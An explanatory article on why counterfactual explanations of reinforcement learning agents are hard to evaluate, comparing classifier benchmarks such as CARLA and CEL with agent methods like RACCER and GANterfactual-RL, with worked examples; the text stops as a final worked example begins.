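# Why counterfactual explanations in reinforcement learning are hard to evaluate without a standard benchmark

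## What is a counterfactual explanation of a reinforcement learning agent, and what would a benchmark for it measure?

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to change for a model or an agent to decide differently. The usual example is a refused loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their version of the example, a bank refuses a loan to a person who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that it would have approved the loan if the person had earned £45,000. This explanation describes how the decision depended on facts about the applicant, without describing the model's inner workings, which may involve millions of variables. The applicant can dispute those facts or try to change them before applying again.

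Most research on counterfactual explanations concerns classifiers, models that sort an input into one of several categories, such as "approve" and "refuse". Fewer researchers have applied them to reinforcement learning agents, which make a series of decisions in a game, in traffic or in a hospital. Several methods now produce counterfactual explanations of such agents, but the field has no common test of how well these methods work.

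Wachter and colleagues define the explanation as a conditional. The model gave score p because certain variables had certain values; had they taken other values, with everything else unchanged, the score would have been p′. Many such conditionals hold for any one refusal (an income of £90,000 would presumably do as well), so the ideal is the "closest possible world", the one in which least has changed. Write x for the original input, x′ for the counterfactual, f for the model, y′ for the desired output and d for a measure of distance. The problem is then to

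minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′.

In practice a program can minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) instead. The first term grows as the model's output f(x′) gets further from the desired output y′, the second grows with the size of the change from x to x′, and λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

### An agent on a small grid

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error in an environment, which is a simulated or real task with its own rules. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) test an explanation method on a five-by-five grid where the agent has to shoot a dragon. The shot works only from the dragon's row or column, and trees and walls in the middle column can block it. The agent can move, SHOOT, or CHOP down an obstacle next to it, and a wall is harder to chop down than a tree.

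Suppose the agent is in the dragon's row, beside a wall, and steps up. A user asks why it did not shoot. A counterfactual explanation is that the agent would have shot if the wall had not been there. The state of the grid corresponds to the loan application, and the agent's action to the bank's decision.

The arrangement of the pieces at one moment is a state, s. In each state the agent picks an action, a, and the environment returns a reward, which is a number r, and a new state. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the subject, write the whole task as (S, A, P, R, γ): the set of states, the set of actions, the transition function that gives the next state, the rewards, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. What the agent collects after step t is the return,

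Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

A policy, π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and training aims to find the policy with the highest return. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

A small example shows how these quantities determine a decision. On the dragon grid, an ordinary action gives a reward of −1 and a successful shot gives 10. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that chopping a wall gives −5 (an invented figure), and that a detour of three moves also opens a line to the dragon. Chopping the wall and then shooting returns −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4. The detour returns −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58, so a well-trained agent takes the detour. If the wall were a tree, which gives −1 to chop, chopping and then shooting would return −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the agent would chop. With no obstacle, it would shoot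 at once and receive 10.

The same state therefore has different counterfactuals for different questions. If the user asks "why not SHOOT?", the wall has to be removed, but for "why not CHOP?" it only has to become a tree. The action the user asks about is the target action, a′, and a state paired with a target action is a query. For each query (s, a′), a method has to return a state s′ close to s for which π(s′) = a′. Most policies of interest are neural networks, for which nobody can work out s′ by hand, so the method has to search for s′ or generate it.

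Some similar-sounding work uses reinforcement learning to generate counterfactual explanations of classifiers, not of agents. ReLACE, a method that Gajcin and Dusparic review, trains a reinforcement learning agent to alter a classifier's input step by step, with rewards for staying close to the original and for reaching the desired class. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026) describes a method of the same type, with a separate environment for every dataset. Because these methods explain classifiers, researchers test them on classifier datasets, and the lack of a benchmark for agents does not affect them. Other research does explain agents, but compares whole courses of action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts six works that compare what the agent did with an alternative sequence of actions, mostly by the rewards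 each would bring. These works address what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, while a counterfactual state addresses what would have led it to act differently.

### Seven properties of a good counterfactual

*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) uses the example of Alice, an invented loan applicant whose bank uses a classifier based on income, credit score, education and age. Plenty of changes to her application would win her the loan, but many of them are useless as advice. Her case illustrates the seven properties that researchers use to judge counterfactuals for classifiers, according to Gajcin and Dusparic's survey.

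| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model really makes the desired decision on the counterfactual. | With $10,000 more income, Alice gets the loan. |
| Proximity | The counterfactual stays close to the original in its features. | A rise of $10,000 is better advice than a rise of $50,000. |
| Sparsity | Few features change. | A higher income alone is better than a higher income and a new degree. |
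| Actionability | Only features that the person can alter change. | Alice cannot become ten years younger. |
| Plausibility (also "data manifold closeness") | The counterfactual could really occur. | Hardly any applicant aged 20 holds a doctorate. |
| Causality | Features that depend on each other change together. | A master's degree takes time, so Alice's age has to rise with it. |
| Recourse | The explanation includes the steps from the original to the counterfactual. | Alice enrols, finishes the degree and applies again. |

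These properties can conflict. Verma and colleagues draw two routes from a refused application across the decision boundary to approval. The shorter route ends at a combination of features unlike any in the training data, while the longer one keeps to combinations that occur there. A method that scores best on proximity may therefore score worse on plausibility, so methods can't be ranked overall until someone decides how much each property should count.

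Each property also needs a formula before it can be measured. Gajcin and Dusparic define proximity as 1 − ‖x − x′‖₁, one minus the sum of the absolute differences between the features. They define sparsity as ‖x − x′‖₀ / S, the number of changed features divided by the total number of features (S here is that total, not the set of states). If the dragon grid counts as 25 features, one per square, removing the wall changes one feature, for a sparsity of 0.04. Moving the agent to a square with a clear shot changes two, the square it leaves and the square it enters, for a sparsity of 0.08. The same two explanations would get different sparsity values if the grid were described by the coordinates of its pieces.

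Plausibility is defined even more loosely. In classifier research, some researchers measure the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest real example, some measure the density of examples along the path to it, and others train a second model to represent realistic inputs. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore conclude that what counts as realistic remains open to interpretation. For the dragon grid, they wrote a sensible rule that works only for that game: a state is realistic if it contains an agent and a dragon and has trees and walls only in the middle column.

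### The parts of a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and a metric that represents some task or ability and that a community of researchers has adopted as its shared framework for comparing methods. This definition, which others have since adapted, is stricter than everyday usage, where "benchmark" and "dataset" are near-synonyms. A well-made test published by one research group is not a benchmark in this sense until other groups use it.

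*Sionna Bench* (2026), a paper on wireless communications, divides a benchmark into a motivating comparison, a task sample and performance measures. ImageNet, the image collection behind much of modern computer vision, had all three because it came with a competition as well as pictures. Published code lets others reproduce a method exactly but supplies no comparison. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) points out that the same dataset can serve different comparisons, since one benchmark may use it to measure the speed of hardware, subject to a minimum accuracy, while another uses it to find the most accurate algorithm.

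A benchmark for counterfactual explanations of agents has six parts: tasks, models to explain, queries, measures, baselines and a protocol. The tasks are environments with fixed rules and rewards, like the dragon grid. Reinforcement learning already has many of these, and researchers routinely use them to compare agents by the return each one earns in the same environment. A benchmark for explanations has to keep the agent fixed as well, because it compares different methods of explaining that agent.

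Whether a counterfactual question makes sense depends on the agent. For a user study, Gajcin and Dusparic trained two agents on their grid with different reward functions. When a wall blocks the way, one agent goes around it to save cost and the other chops it down to save time. "Why not CHOP?" is a reasonable question about the first agent but not about the second, which does chop. Two groups that use the same grid but train their own agents may therefore be testing their methods on different problems without noticing.

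A benchmark also needs a fixed set of queries, because some are far harder than others. If the dragon stands in the rightmost column, a well-trained agent never needs to move LEFT, and a search through the states that the agent reaches in play may find no counterfactual for that action. A search method will therefore look weaker on a test set with many such queries than on one without them. The benchmark must also define its measures as exact formulas, including how a state is converted into a list of features. Its baselines are existing methods with known scores on the same queries. Without those scores for comparison, a reader can learn little from a sparsity of 0.11.

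The protocol covers the remaining rules: how to prepare the data, how much tuning to allow, and what to do when a method returns nothing. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) writes the score of a method F as S(F; B, Π, T, C), where B is the benchmark's construction, Π the evaluation protocol, T the tuning procedure and C the permitted resources. If any of the last three is left out, comparisons that look identical may be unequal.

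Which method explains an agent faster can depend on how many explanations the user wants and whether the protocol counts training time. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared four methods on a simulated bike-sharing scheme. GANterfactual-RL needed around 16 hours of training and then produced each counterfactual in less than a millisecond. RACCER needed no training but took about 191 seconds per counterfactual.

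### What the survey claims

In a survey posted in 2022 and published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2024, Gajcin and Dusparic observe that researchers test counterfactual methods for classifiers on datasets that recur in several papers, such as German Credit (records of loan applicants), Breast Cancer (medical data) and MNIST (images of handwritten digits). For reinforcement learning, they write, "there is no established benchmark environment for the evaluation of counterfactual explanations". The work they considered used Atari video games. They call for benchmark environments that include tasks with several goals, with competing objectives and with an element of chance.

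The claim is that the field lacks an "established" environment, meaning one that researchers have agreed on. It is not that environments are scarce or that nobody evaluates anything. Taken literally, the claim is rather modest, since an agreed environment would settle the tasks but leave the agents, the queries and the protocol as open as before.

The same researchers saw little change by August 2026. Gajcin and colleagues write that counterfactual methods for agents have so far been run only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games, and that a lack of open tools for generating and evaluating the explanations holds the work back. They had some reason to stress this gap, because they were presenting their own software library to fill it. Still, for their own comparison they had to adapt the bike-sharing simulation, train an agent on it and write three plausibility rules specific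 to bikes and docking stations.

Gajcin qualified the contrast with classifiers in AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), an interview from the November after the survey first appeared. She said that both fields lack consistent evaluation metrics and benchmark tasks. This is in slight tension with the survey's list of classifier datasets, but the two statements are compatible if a shared dataset is only one part of a benchmark. Two groups that explain loan decisions can at least start from the same applicants, even if they train different classifiers and measure proximity differently.

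## How do shared datasets help researchers compare counterfactual methods for classifiers?

Researchers who explain classifiers can start from data that others have already published. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of counterfactual methods, uses a version of German Credit with 1,000 loan applicants and 18 features. Seven features are numbers and 11 are categories, such as the purpose of the loan. The applicants are labeled as belonging to one of two classes, with 70% in one and 30% in the other.

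To test a method on this table, a group trains a classifier on some of the rows, runs it on the rest, and selects the applicants the classifier refuses as the cases to explain. Another group can download the same file and repeat every step with its own method.

The table also supplies a fixed set of realistic cases. As Gajcin and Dusparic point out, researchers let the training data stand for everything that could really occur, and many methods look for their counterfactuals there. The simplest method searches the table for the most similar applicant whom the classifier accepts, and returns that person. Guidotti, in the 2022 review *Counterfactual Explanations and How to Find Them*, also uses the known cases to measure how unrealistic a set of counterfactuals is:

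implausibility = (1/|C|) Σ min d(x′, x).

Here C is the set of counterfactuals, d is a distance, and the minimum is taken over all known cases x. A counterfactual identical to a known case scores 0. Guidotti acknowledges that the measure can miss impossible combinations. For example, if a real applicant is 40 and has worked for 20 years, changing only the age to 25 gives a counterfactual that is still close to a real case, even though it implies the applicant started work at five.

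In the image dataset MNIST, the features are pixel brightness values, and a counterfactual for a handwritten 4 might be a similar image that the classifier labels as a 9. Gajcin and Dusparic cite four papers that tested counterfactual methods on MNIST, and two each for German Credit and Breast Cancer. That is fairly weak evidence that the datasets are standard, but it does mean that some methods have been tested on the same data.

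The Adult dataset comes from the 1994 United States census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The HELOC dataset holds 10,459 credit records with 23 numerical features. The credit-scoring company FICO released it for a 2018 competition on explainable models.

### From separate tests to a common library

Shared datasets did not immediately lead researchers to compare their new methods with each other. Guidotti observes that papers introducing a counterfactual method typically compared it with the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues and with variants of the new method. These tests can show whether a new method improves on the 2017 one, but not which of two new methods is better, because they don't compare the two directly.

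Methods were hard to compare partly because of their code. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) wrote in *CARLA* that people chose a method mainly by what was readily available. When the team gathered the published implementations, they found that many contained little more than installation notes and commands for repeating the original experiments. Some worked with only one of the two main programming frameworks for neural networks.

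The Counterfactual And Recourse Library is a Python library that provides 11 counterfactual methods through a common interface. Its developers used three datasets: Adult, Give Me Some Credit (data on borrowers, for predicting financial distress within two years) and COMPAS (criminal records, for predicting reoffending). For each dataset they trained two classifiers, a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a small neural network. They then applied the methods to the people who had received an unfavourable prediction.

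Pawelczyk and colleagues measured the cost of a counterfactual by its sparsity and by the average size of the change, where d is the number of features:

average change = ‖x − x′‖₁ / d.

They also counted redundant changes by setting the features back to their original values one after another. If a counterfactual raises an applicant's income and shortens the loan, and the applicant is still approved when the loan goes back to its original length, then the shorter loan was unnecessary.

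Among the methods that treat features as independent, none was best on every measure. AR, AR-LIME and DiCE changed the fewest features. CEM made the smallest changes overall. Growing Spheres, which searches randomly in a widening area around the original case, was the fastest, at about 0.01 seconds.

The results also varied with the classifier. On Adult, the method of Wachter and colleagues succeeded in every case for the logistic regression but in only half of the cases for the neural network, and its average time rose from 0.03 to 15.72 seconds. Pawelczyk and colleagues would have missed both the failures and the slowdown if they had tested only the logistic regression.

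### A stricter protocol: CEL

The Counterfactual Explanations Library (CEL), from July 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to standardize the conditions of the comparison. Furman and colleagues object that CARLA does not enforce one set of models, preprocessing steps and constraints, so its users can still run comparisons that differ in all three. They had their own library to promote, but their objection is consistent with CARLA's design, which lets users plug in their own models.

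CEL has 18 datasets. Thirteen are for classification, including German Credit, Adult and HELOC, and five are for regression, where the model predicts a number. The datasets range in size from 178 wines to 93,888 loans. A few are artificial and have only two features.

The library has 14 methods. Ten are local, meaning they explain one case at a time. AReS and GLOBE-CE are global methods, which look for a change, or a direction of change, that works for everyone the model rejects. GLANCE and T-CREx do the same for groups of people.

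Furman and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation. They divide each dataset into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until every part has served once as the test set. In each round, they train the model to be explained and label the data with its predictions. They then fit a second model, a masked autoregressive flow, to estimate how common an input is within each class. Finally, they generate counterfactuals for the test cases that did not receive the target prediction. They do this for a logistic regression and a neural network in classification, and for a linear regression and a neural network in regression.

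They measure four properties. Their descriptions amount to the following formulas. Here n is the number of counterfactuals, m is the number of features (m₁ numerical and m₂ categorical), and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

| Property | Measure in CEL | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Share of counterfactuals that receive the target prediction | (1/n) Σ 1[f(x′) = y′] |
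| Proximity | Euclidean distance for numerical features, combined with Hamming distance (a count of mismatches) where there are also categories | (m₁/m) · Euclidean + (m₂/m) · Hamming |
| Sparsity | Share of features that change | (1/m) Σ 1[x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ] |
| Plausibility | Log-likelihood of the counterfactual according to the second model | log p(x′), with p estimated for the target class |

For regression, the target is the original prediction plus 20% of the predicted variable's range, and validity becomes the average distance between this target and the new prediction.

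Suppose a counterfactual in German Credit changes the purpose of the loan and lowers the amount by a fifth of its range. In the proximity formula, the Euclidean part is 0.2, with a weight of 7/18. If the Hamming part is the share of categories that changed, it is 1/11, with a weight of 11/18, and the distance is 0.078 + 0.056, or about 0.13. If the Hamming part is the number of categories that changed, the distance is about 0.69. Two programmers working from the same verbal description could easily get these two different distances.

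### What CEL found

Most of the local methods reached perfect validity on the classification datasets, so they differed on the other measures, and no method was best on all of these. CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals and SACE the most distant, while DiCE changed the fewest features. Counterfactuals from PPCEF and CCHVAE, which both rely on a generative model of the data, had higher log-likelihoods than those from DiCE and CADEX. This is the conflict between proximity and plausibility that Verma and colleagues described.

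Average running times in this part of the test ranged from 11.70 seconds for CCHVAE to 474.4 seconds for CEGP. Furman and colleagues also report a time of under one second for the method of Wachter and colleagues, which they left out of the chart of local methods for classification. On the regression datasets, that method beat CEARM, its only competitor, on every measure. The finding that no method wins everywhere therefore applies to classification, where enough methods were compared to make it meaningful.

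AReS had the lowest success rate that Furman and colleagues single out. Its validity on the Adult dataset was 0.17, so its changes produced the desired prediction for only about one person in six. AReS searches for one fixed change for everybody, but an increase in working hours that lifts one person over the threshold may leave another far below it. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE vary the size of the change from person to person, and both reached perfect or nearly perfect validity.

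AReS did produce closer counterfactuals when it succeeded. T-CREx shows the same pattern among the group methods. Its counterfactuals were closer and more plausible than GLANCE's, but its success rate was very low. A method that solves only the easy cases should have a low average distance, because easy cases need small changes. Readers who look at proximity without validity will probably overrate both methods.

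### Why the same dataset can still give different rankings

Furman and colleagues say that rankings of methods were unstable because earlier studies split the data, prepared the features, set constraints and trained the models in different ways. CEL holds most of these choices constant and averages its main results over the two models, so those results do not show how much each choice matters, though other comparisons give some idea.

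In both CARLA and CEL, DiCE is among the methods that change the fewest features, but Guidotti found that it changed many when he used it to explain the refusal of a German Credit applicant. In his wider test, CEM and a brute-force search made the fewest changes. The difference is probably because he requested several counterfactuals at once. DiCE is designed to make its counterfactuals differ from one another, which is hard to do while changing only one feature in each. Reported running times also differ. With default settings, every library method in Guidotti's test except brute force took more than a minute on average, including the method of Wachter and colleagues, which took under a second in CEL.

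Datasets with the same name may also contain different data. Pawelczyk and colleagues use 45,222 rows of Adult and reduce each categorical feature to two values, so that a person's country becomes "US" or "Non-US". Furman and colleagues use 32,561 rows and keep the original categories. After processing, the first version has 20 features and the second has 12, so a counterfactual that changes one numerical feature has a sparsity of 0.05 in the first and 0.083 in the second. The versions of Give Me Some Credit differ even more. CARLA's has 150,000 borrowers, 93% of them in the favourable class, while CEL's has 16,714, split evenly between the classes.

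Retraining the model is another, perhaps more serious, source of variation. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested whether counterfactuals remain valid after the model changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. One kind was retraining the network on the same data with a different random seed, which altered only 4.57% of the predictions on test cases. Yet on the Breast Cancer dataset, only half of the counterfactuals from the method of Wachter and colleagues and 11% of those from a method called APΔS were still valid for the retrained networks.

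Anyone can use a shared dataset to train a classifier of the same type with about the same accuracy, but its decision boundary will be slightly different. A counterfactual that lies just across the original boundary may not lie across the new one. For an exact comparison, researchers have to share the trained model as well as the data and training procedure.

Kostrzewa and Zięba found no stable ranking of methods across the eight kinds of change. When they shifted the network's parameters slightly, the change APΔS was designed for, 94% of its counterfactuals on the Breast Cancer dataset stayed valid. Each earlier method had been tested only on changes its inventors selected, so the published scores measured robustness to different changes.

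Shared datasets also show how much a method's score depends on which counterfactuals the score counts. On Wine Quality, 72.8% of the counterfactuals from a method called ROAR-LIME were valid for the original network. Of those, 93.1% stayed valid after the changes to the network, so 67.8% of all requests had a counterfactual that worked both before and after.

### A worked example: which change is smaller?

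Even with the same data and the same trained model, researchers have to decide how to compare changes in different units. A change in income and a change in the length of a loan need a common scale before anyone can say which is smaller. The usual solution is to divide each change by some measure sⱼ of how much that feature varies:

D(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| / sⱼ.

Kostrzewa and Zięba set sⱼ to the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median. Furman and colleagues scale each numerical feature to run from 0 to 1, which amounts to dividing by its range. Dividing by the standard deviation is also common.

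Suppose a bank refuses a loan applicant, and either of two changes would reverse the decision. Option A raises the applicant's income by 20,000, and option B shortens the loan by six months. In this invented dataset, incomes have a range of 200,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000, while loan lengths have a range of 40 months and a standard deviation of 10 months.

| Option | Change divided by range | Change divided by standard deviation |
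|---|---|---|
| A: income rises by 20,000 | 20,000 / 200,000 = **0.10** | 20,000 / 20,000 = 1.0 |
| B: loan is 6 months shorter | 6 / 40 = 0.15 | 6 / 10 = **0.6** |

Option A is closer when changes are divided by the range, and option B is closer when they are divided by the standard deviation. The factor 1/m is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the order. The order changes because a few very high earners stretch the range of incomes to ten standard deviations, while the range of loan lengths is only four. Dividing by the range instead of the standard deviation therefore shrinks changes in income more than changes in loan length.

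Suppose one group's method returns A and another's returns B. Both counterfactuals are valid and both change one feature, so validity and sparsity cannot distinguish between them. Each group could pick a standard distance formula and truthfully report that its method found the closer counterfactual. Neither formula measures whether this applicant would find it easier to earn more or to repay sooner.

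The example shows that a reversal can happen, but not that it is common. Guidotti tried several distance functions in his comparison, and most gave similar results. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares the direction of two inputs and ignores their size, made the counterfactuals more diverse but less similar to the original input. The choice of scale probably matters most when two methods have nearly equal scores, or when a feature such as income has a few extreme values.

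### How much do classifier researchers really share?

Four comparisons of classifier methods, published between 2021 and 2026, overlap less than talk of standard datasets would suggest.

| Comparison | Datasets | Classifiers explained | Methods | Main distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Adult, COMPAS, Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression, neural network | 11 | Share of features changed; average change |
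| Guidotti | Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, HELOC | Random forest, neural network | About a dozen | Euclidean for numbers, Jaccard for categories |
| Furman and colleagues | 18, including Adult, German Credit, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC | Logistic regression, neural network | 14 | Euclidean and Hamming, on features scaled from 0 to 1 |
| Kostrzewa and Zięba | Breast Cancer, Diabetes, HELOC, Wine Quality | Neural network | 8 | Average change divided by median absolute deviation |

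No dataset appears in all four, although Adult and HELOC each appear in three. Some of the apparent overlap is only in the names. The Diabetes dataset in CEL has 442 rows and a number to predict, while Kostrzewa and Zięba use Pima Indians Diabetes, which has two classes. Gajcin and Dusparic name three datasets as typical, but CEL includes only one of them, German Credit. It has a smaller set of handwritten digits in place of MNIST.

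The four comparisons agree more on baselines. All of them include the method of Wachter and colleagues, so a reader can at least see how the other methods perform relative to it under each set of conditions. Guidotti nevertheless wrote that there was no standard agreement on how to evaluate these methods objectively, and he offered his own results as a showcase, not as "absolute truth".

Classifier researchers have public data, free code and a common baseline, which is an advantage over a field where each group builds its own task. They do not yet have an agreed version of each dataset, set of trained models and cases, or formula for distance. CEL supplies most of these for anyone who adopts it, but it is only a few months old.

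Researchers have been slow to adopt a shared protocol, even in work that followed CEL. Maciej Zięba co-wrote both CEL and the September 2026 study of robustness, and the two projects come from the same university. They share only one dataset, HELOC, and measure distance on it differently. There was a reason to build something new, because CEL does not test what happens when a model changes. But both groups have released their code, so anyone can check whether the results agree by running both on the same credit records.

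## Why can the classifier datasets and measures not be carried over to reinforcement learning?

A dataset like German Credit cannot be used to test explanations of an agent, because it contains applicants but no actions and no rules for what happens after an action. A programmer could turn it into a one-step task in which an agent approves or refuses each applicant and earns a reward for being right, but that agent would just be a classifier.

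Explanation methods for classifiers do carry over to reinforcement learning, at least mechanically. Gajcin and Dusparic point out in their survey that a classifier and a policy both take in a list of features and return one output, so a method that needs only inputs and outputs can run on either. Researchers have already reused LIME and SHAP, which score how much each feature contributed to a decision, in this way. The difficulty is in choosing the test cases and deciding what makes a counterfactual good.

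### No training set

A classifier is trained on an existing dataset, but a reinforcement learning agent has no such dataset. Once trained, the agent may visit only a small part of the states its environment allows. The survey suggests the most straightforward substitute, which is to run the trained agent and record the states it visits as the dataset.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, built a dataset by recording the states an agent reached while playing the Atari game Pacman, and described three problems with this approach. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, an agent that has learned a few good routes keeps returning to the same states, and some actions are much more common than others. To get more varied states, the team made the agent act at random 20% of the time, but did not record the states where it did so. They then removed duplicates and reduced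 the number of examples of common actions to match the rare ones.

This cleaning changed the results considerably. For one agent, the method produced valid counterfactuals in 59% of test cases after training on the cleaned recording. Without the cleaning, validity on the same test cases fell to 45%, and the share of colour values that the counterfactuals left unchanged fell from 73% to 50%. A reader who saw only the scores might think they came from two different methods.

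The results also depend on the agent. Huber and colleagues trained three Pacman agents with different rewards and applied their method to each.

| Agent | What earned it rewards | Valid counterfactuals | Colour values unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | The game's usual points, with blue ghosts worth the most | 59% | 73% |
| Power-pill | Eating power pills only | 49% | 70% |
| Fear-ghost | Every step it survived the ghosts | 46% | 45% |

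The game and the method were the same throughout, but the test cases came from each agent's own play. So we can't tell from the scores whether the fear-ghost agent is harder to explain or its play just produced harder test cases. As on the dragon grid, two groups can use the same game and still have different queries.

Without a training set, researchers also lose their usual standard of plausibility. Guidotti's measure is the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest known case, and for an agent the known cases are the states in the recording. On the dragon grid, one agent goes around walls and the other chops them down. The second agent often stands beside a gap where a wall used to be, so a counterfactual showing that state gets a perfect score of 0. The first agent may never have been in that state, and then the same state gets a worse score even though the game is the same.

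Researchers can avoid this by accepting every state that the rules of the game allow, as Gajcin and Dusparic did for the dragon grid. That standard is the same for all agents but more lenient, because it also accepts states that no competent agent would enter.

### Similar states can be far apart

Classifier researchers treat each case, such as an applicant, as independent of the others. They have no rules for how one case changes into another, so they use the distance between the two cases' features as a rough guide to how hard the change would be. In a reinforcement learning environment, each state follows from the previous state and the action taken there, and two states with almost the same features may be many actions apart.

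The survey's example is a chess position and the question "In what position would c4c8 be the best move?", where c4c8 means moving a piece from square c4 to c8. Gajcin and Dusparic answered it with FACE, a classifier method that links known cases in a graph and finds the shortest route to a case with a different outcome. FACE returned a position very similar to the original, but no series of legal moves leads from one to the other.

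In chess, a counterfactual can change very few features and still be unreachable, because pawns never move backwards and captured pieces don't return. Suppose the features are the 64 squares, and a counterfactual puts one white pawn a square further back. Only two features change, which gives an excellent sparsity of 0.03, but no sequence of moves leads from the current position to that one.

Even FACE, which is meant to avoid unrealistic jumps, can produce a counterfactual that is plausible but unreachable. It favours paths through dense regions of the data, but a dense region of chess positions contains similar positions from many different games, and one need not lead to another.

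The chess case is one example, and the survey does not estimate how common the problem is. It is probably worst in games like chess, where many moves cannot be undone. On a grid where the agent can always walk back, fewer states are unreachable, although some still require a long detour.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a state can look very different and still be only a few actions away, as Gajcin and Dusparic note in the RACCER paper. On the dragon grid, for example, trees might regrow in squares that don't affect the agent's choice. A measure that counts changed features would penalise this counterfactual for the regrown trees, even though nobody has to make them regrow.

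The distance also depends on where the path begins. For a refused loan, "had you earned more" and "if you earn more" describe the same change, and classifier researchers use the two forms interchangeably. For an agent, they require different searches. The software library by Gajcin and colleagues has a method for each. RACCER-Advance starts from the current state and looks for future actions that would lead the agent to decide differently. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and replaces the actions that led to the current state. If a chess agent lost a pawn three moves ago, a position in which it still has the pawn may be close to the earlier position but is unreachable from the current one. A test therefore has to specify whether the path starts from the current state or an earlier one before it can score a counterfactual.

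Environments also have an advantage over classifier data because a simulator already contains the dependencies between features. For loan decisions, someone has to supply the rule that Alice will be older by the time she earns a master's degree. In a simulator, a method that changes the state only through legal actions cannot move a goal that the rules fix in place, even though the goal's coordinates are among the features.

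To use this advantage, researchers need a working simulator rather than a file of recorded states. The simulator must be able to return to any intermediate state so that a method can try different actions from there. Gajcin and colleagues had to add this function to their bike-sharing simulator.

### Outcomes that depend on chance

A researcher can check a classifier's counterfactual by running the model on it once. The same check works for an agent's counterfactual state, but it does not account for what may happen before the agent reaches that state. On the dragon grid, trees and walls can reappear at random, so a new tree may block a clear shot by the time the agent gets into position. In Frozen Lake, another grid task, an agent that tries to move from an icy square sometimes stays where it is.

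In reinforcement learning, conditions can change while someone is following an explanation's advice. The survey compares this with a bank that raises its threshold while an applicant is following last year's advice, so that the applicant does everything recommended and is refused again. Because such advice works only with some probability, researchers have to test the same path many times, and their result depends on the number of trials.

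### RACCER's three measures

Gajcin and Dusparic designed RACCER to take time and chance into account. It searches for a sequence of actions, A, that leads from the original state s to a counterfactual state s′, and scores the sequence on three measures, with lower scores being better.

**Reachability** is the length of the path:

R(s, A) = number of actions in A.

**Policy fidelity** measures how likely the explained agent is to take the path. If the path consists of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ taken in states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, then

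F(s, A) = 1 − p(a₁ | s₁) × p(a₂ | s₂) × … × p(aₙ | sₙ),

where p(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. Gajcin and Dusparic call this "fidelity", which is confusing, because a score of 0 means that the agent is certain to take the path. They give the example of an agent that needs either a red or a blue key to open a door. An explanation might be that the agent would have gone to the door if it had already picked up the red key. If the agent nearly always prefers the blue key, this explanation is misleading, and its poor policy fidelity reflects that.

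**Stochastic uncertainty** is the share of test runs in which the path fails. The program follows the path N times and counts how often the agent chooses the target action a′ at the end:

U(s, A, a′) = 1 − (number of successful runs) / N.

RACCER scales reachability to lie between 0 and 1, combines the three measures into a weighted sum,

L = w₁R + w₂F + w₃U,

and returns the state with the lowest L among those where the agent chooses the target action.

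In the preprint, Gajcin and Dusparic define the last measure in equation 3 as one minus the probability of success, but equation 6 calculates it as the share of successful runs. Minimising L with equation 6 would therefore reward paths for succeeding less often. The 2024 conference version corrects equation 6 to one minus the share of successes, which matches equation 3. It still contains the phrase "maximizing stochastic certainty", although the formula measures uncertainty. Both versions report the same results and mark lower values as better, so the mistake was probably only in the printed equation.

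Both versions also list all three weights as −1. Minimising L with negative weights would favour long, unlikely and unreliable paths, so the program presumably maximises the sum instead.

Policy fidelity has a more serious problem. RACCER calculates the probabilities from the agent's action values with a function called softmax:

p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. In the earlier example on the dragon grid, chopping the wall was worth 4 and the detour 4.58. If these were the only two options, softmax would give the detour a probability of 0.64. Multiplying every reward in the game by ten would not change which option is better, but it would raise the probability to 0.997. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value would choose the detour every time in both cases. Policy fidelity therefore depends partly on the units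 in which a programmer happened to write the rewards, which makes it hard to compare between environments.

Policy fidelity also tends to get worse as the path gets longer, because every additional action multiplies the product by a number below 1. If the agent would take each action with probability 0.9, the score rises from 0.19 for two actions to 0.47 for six. Reachability and policy fidelity therefore both penalise long paths.

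The measures describe a path, so if a method returns only a state, evaluators first have to find a path to it. According to the survey, an exhaustive search for the shortest path would require too much computation in large environments. In practice, the score therefore also depends on how well the evaluators search.

### A worked example: which state is closer?

Suppose a grid has 25 features, one per square, and two methods answer the same query with different states. The agent chooses the target action in both states, so both are valid.

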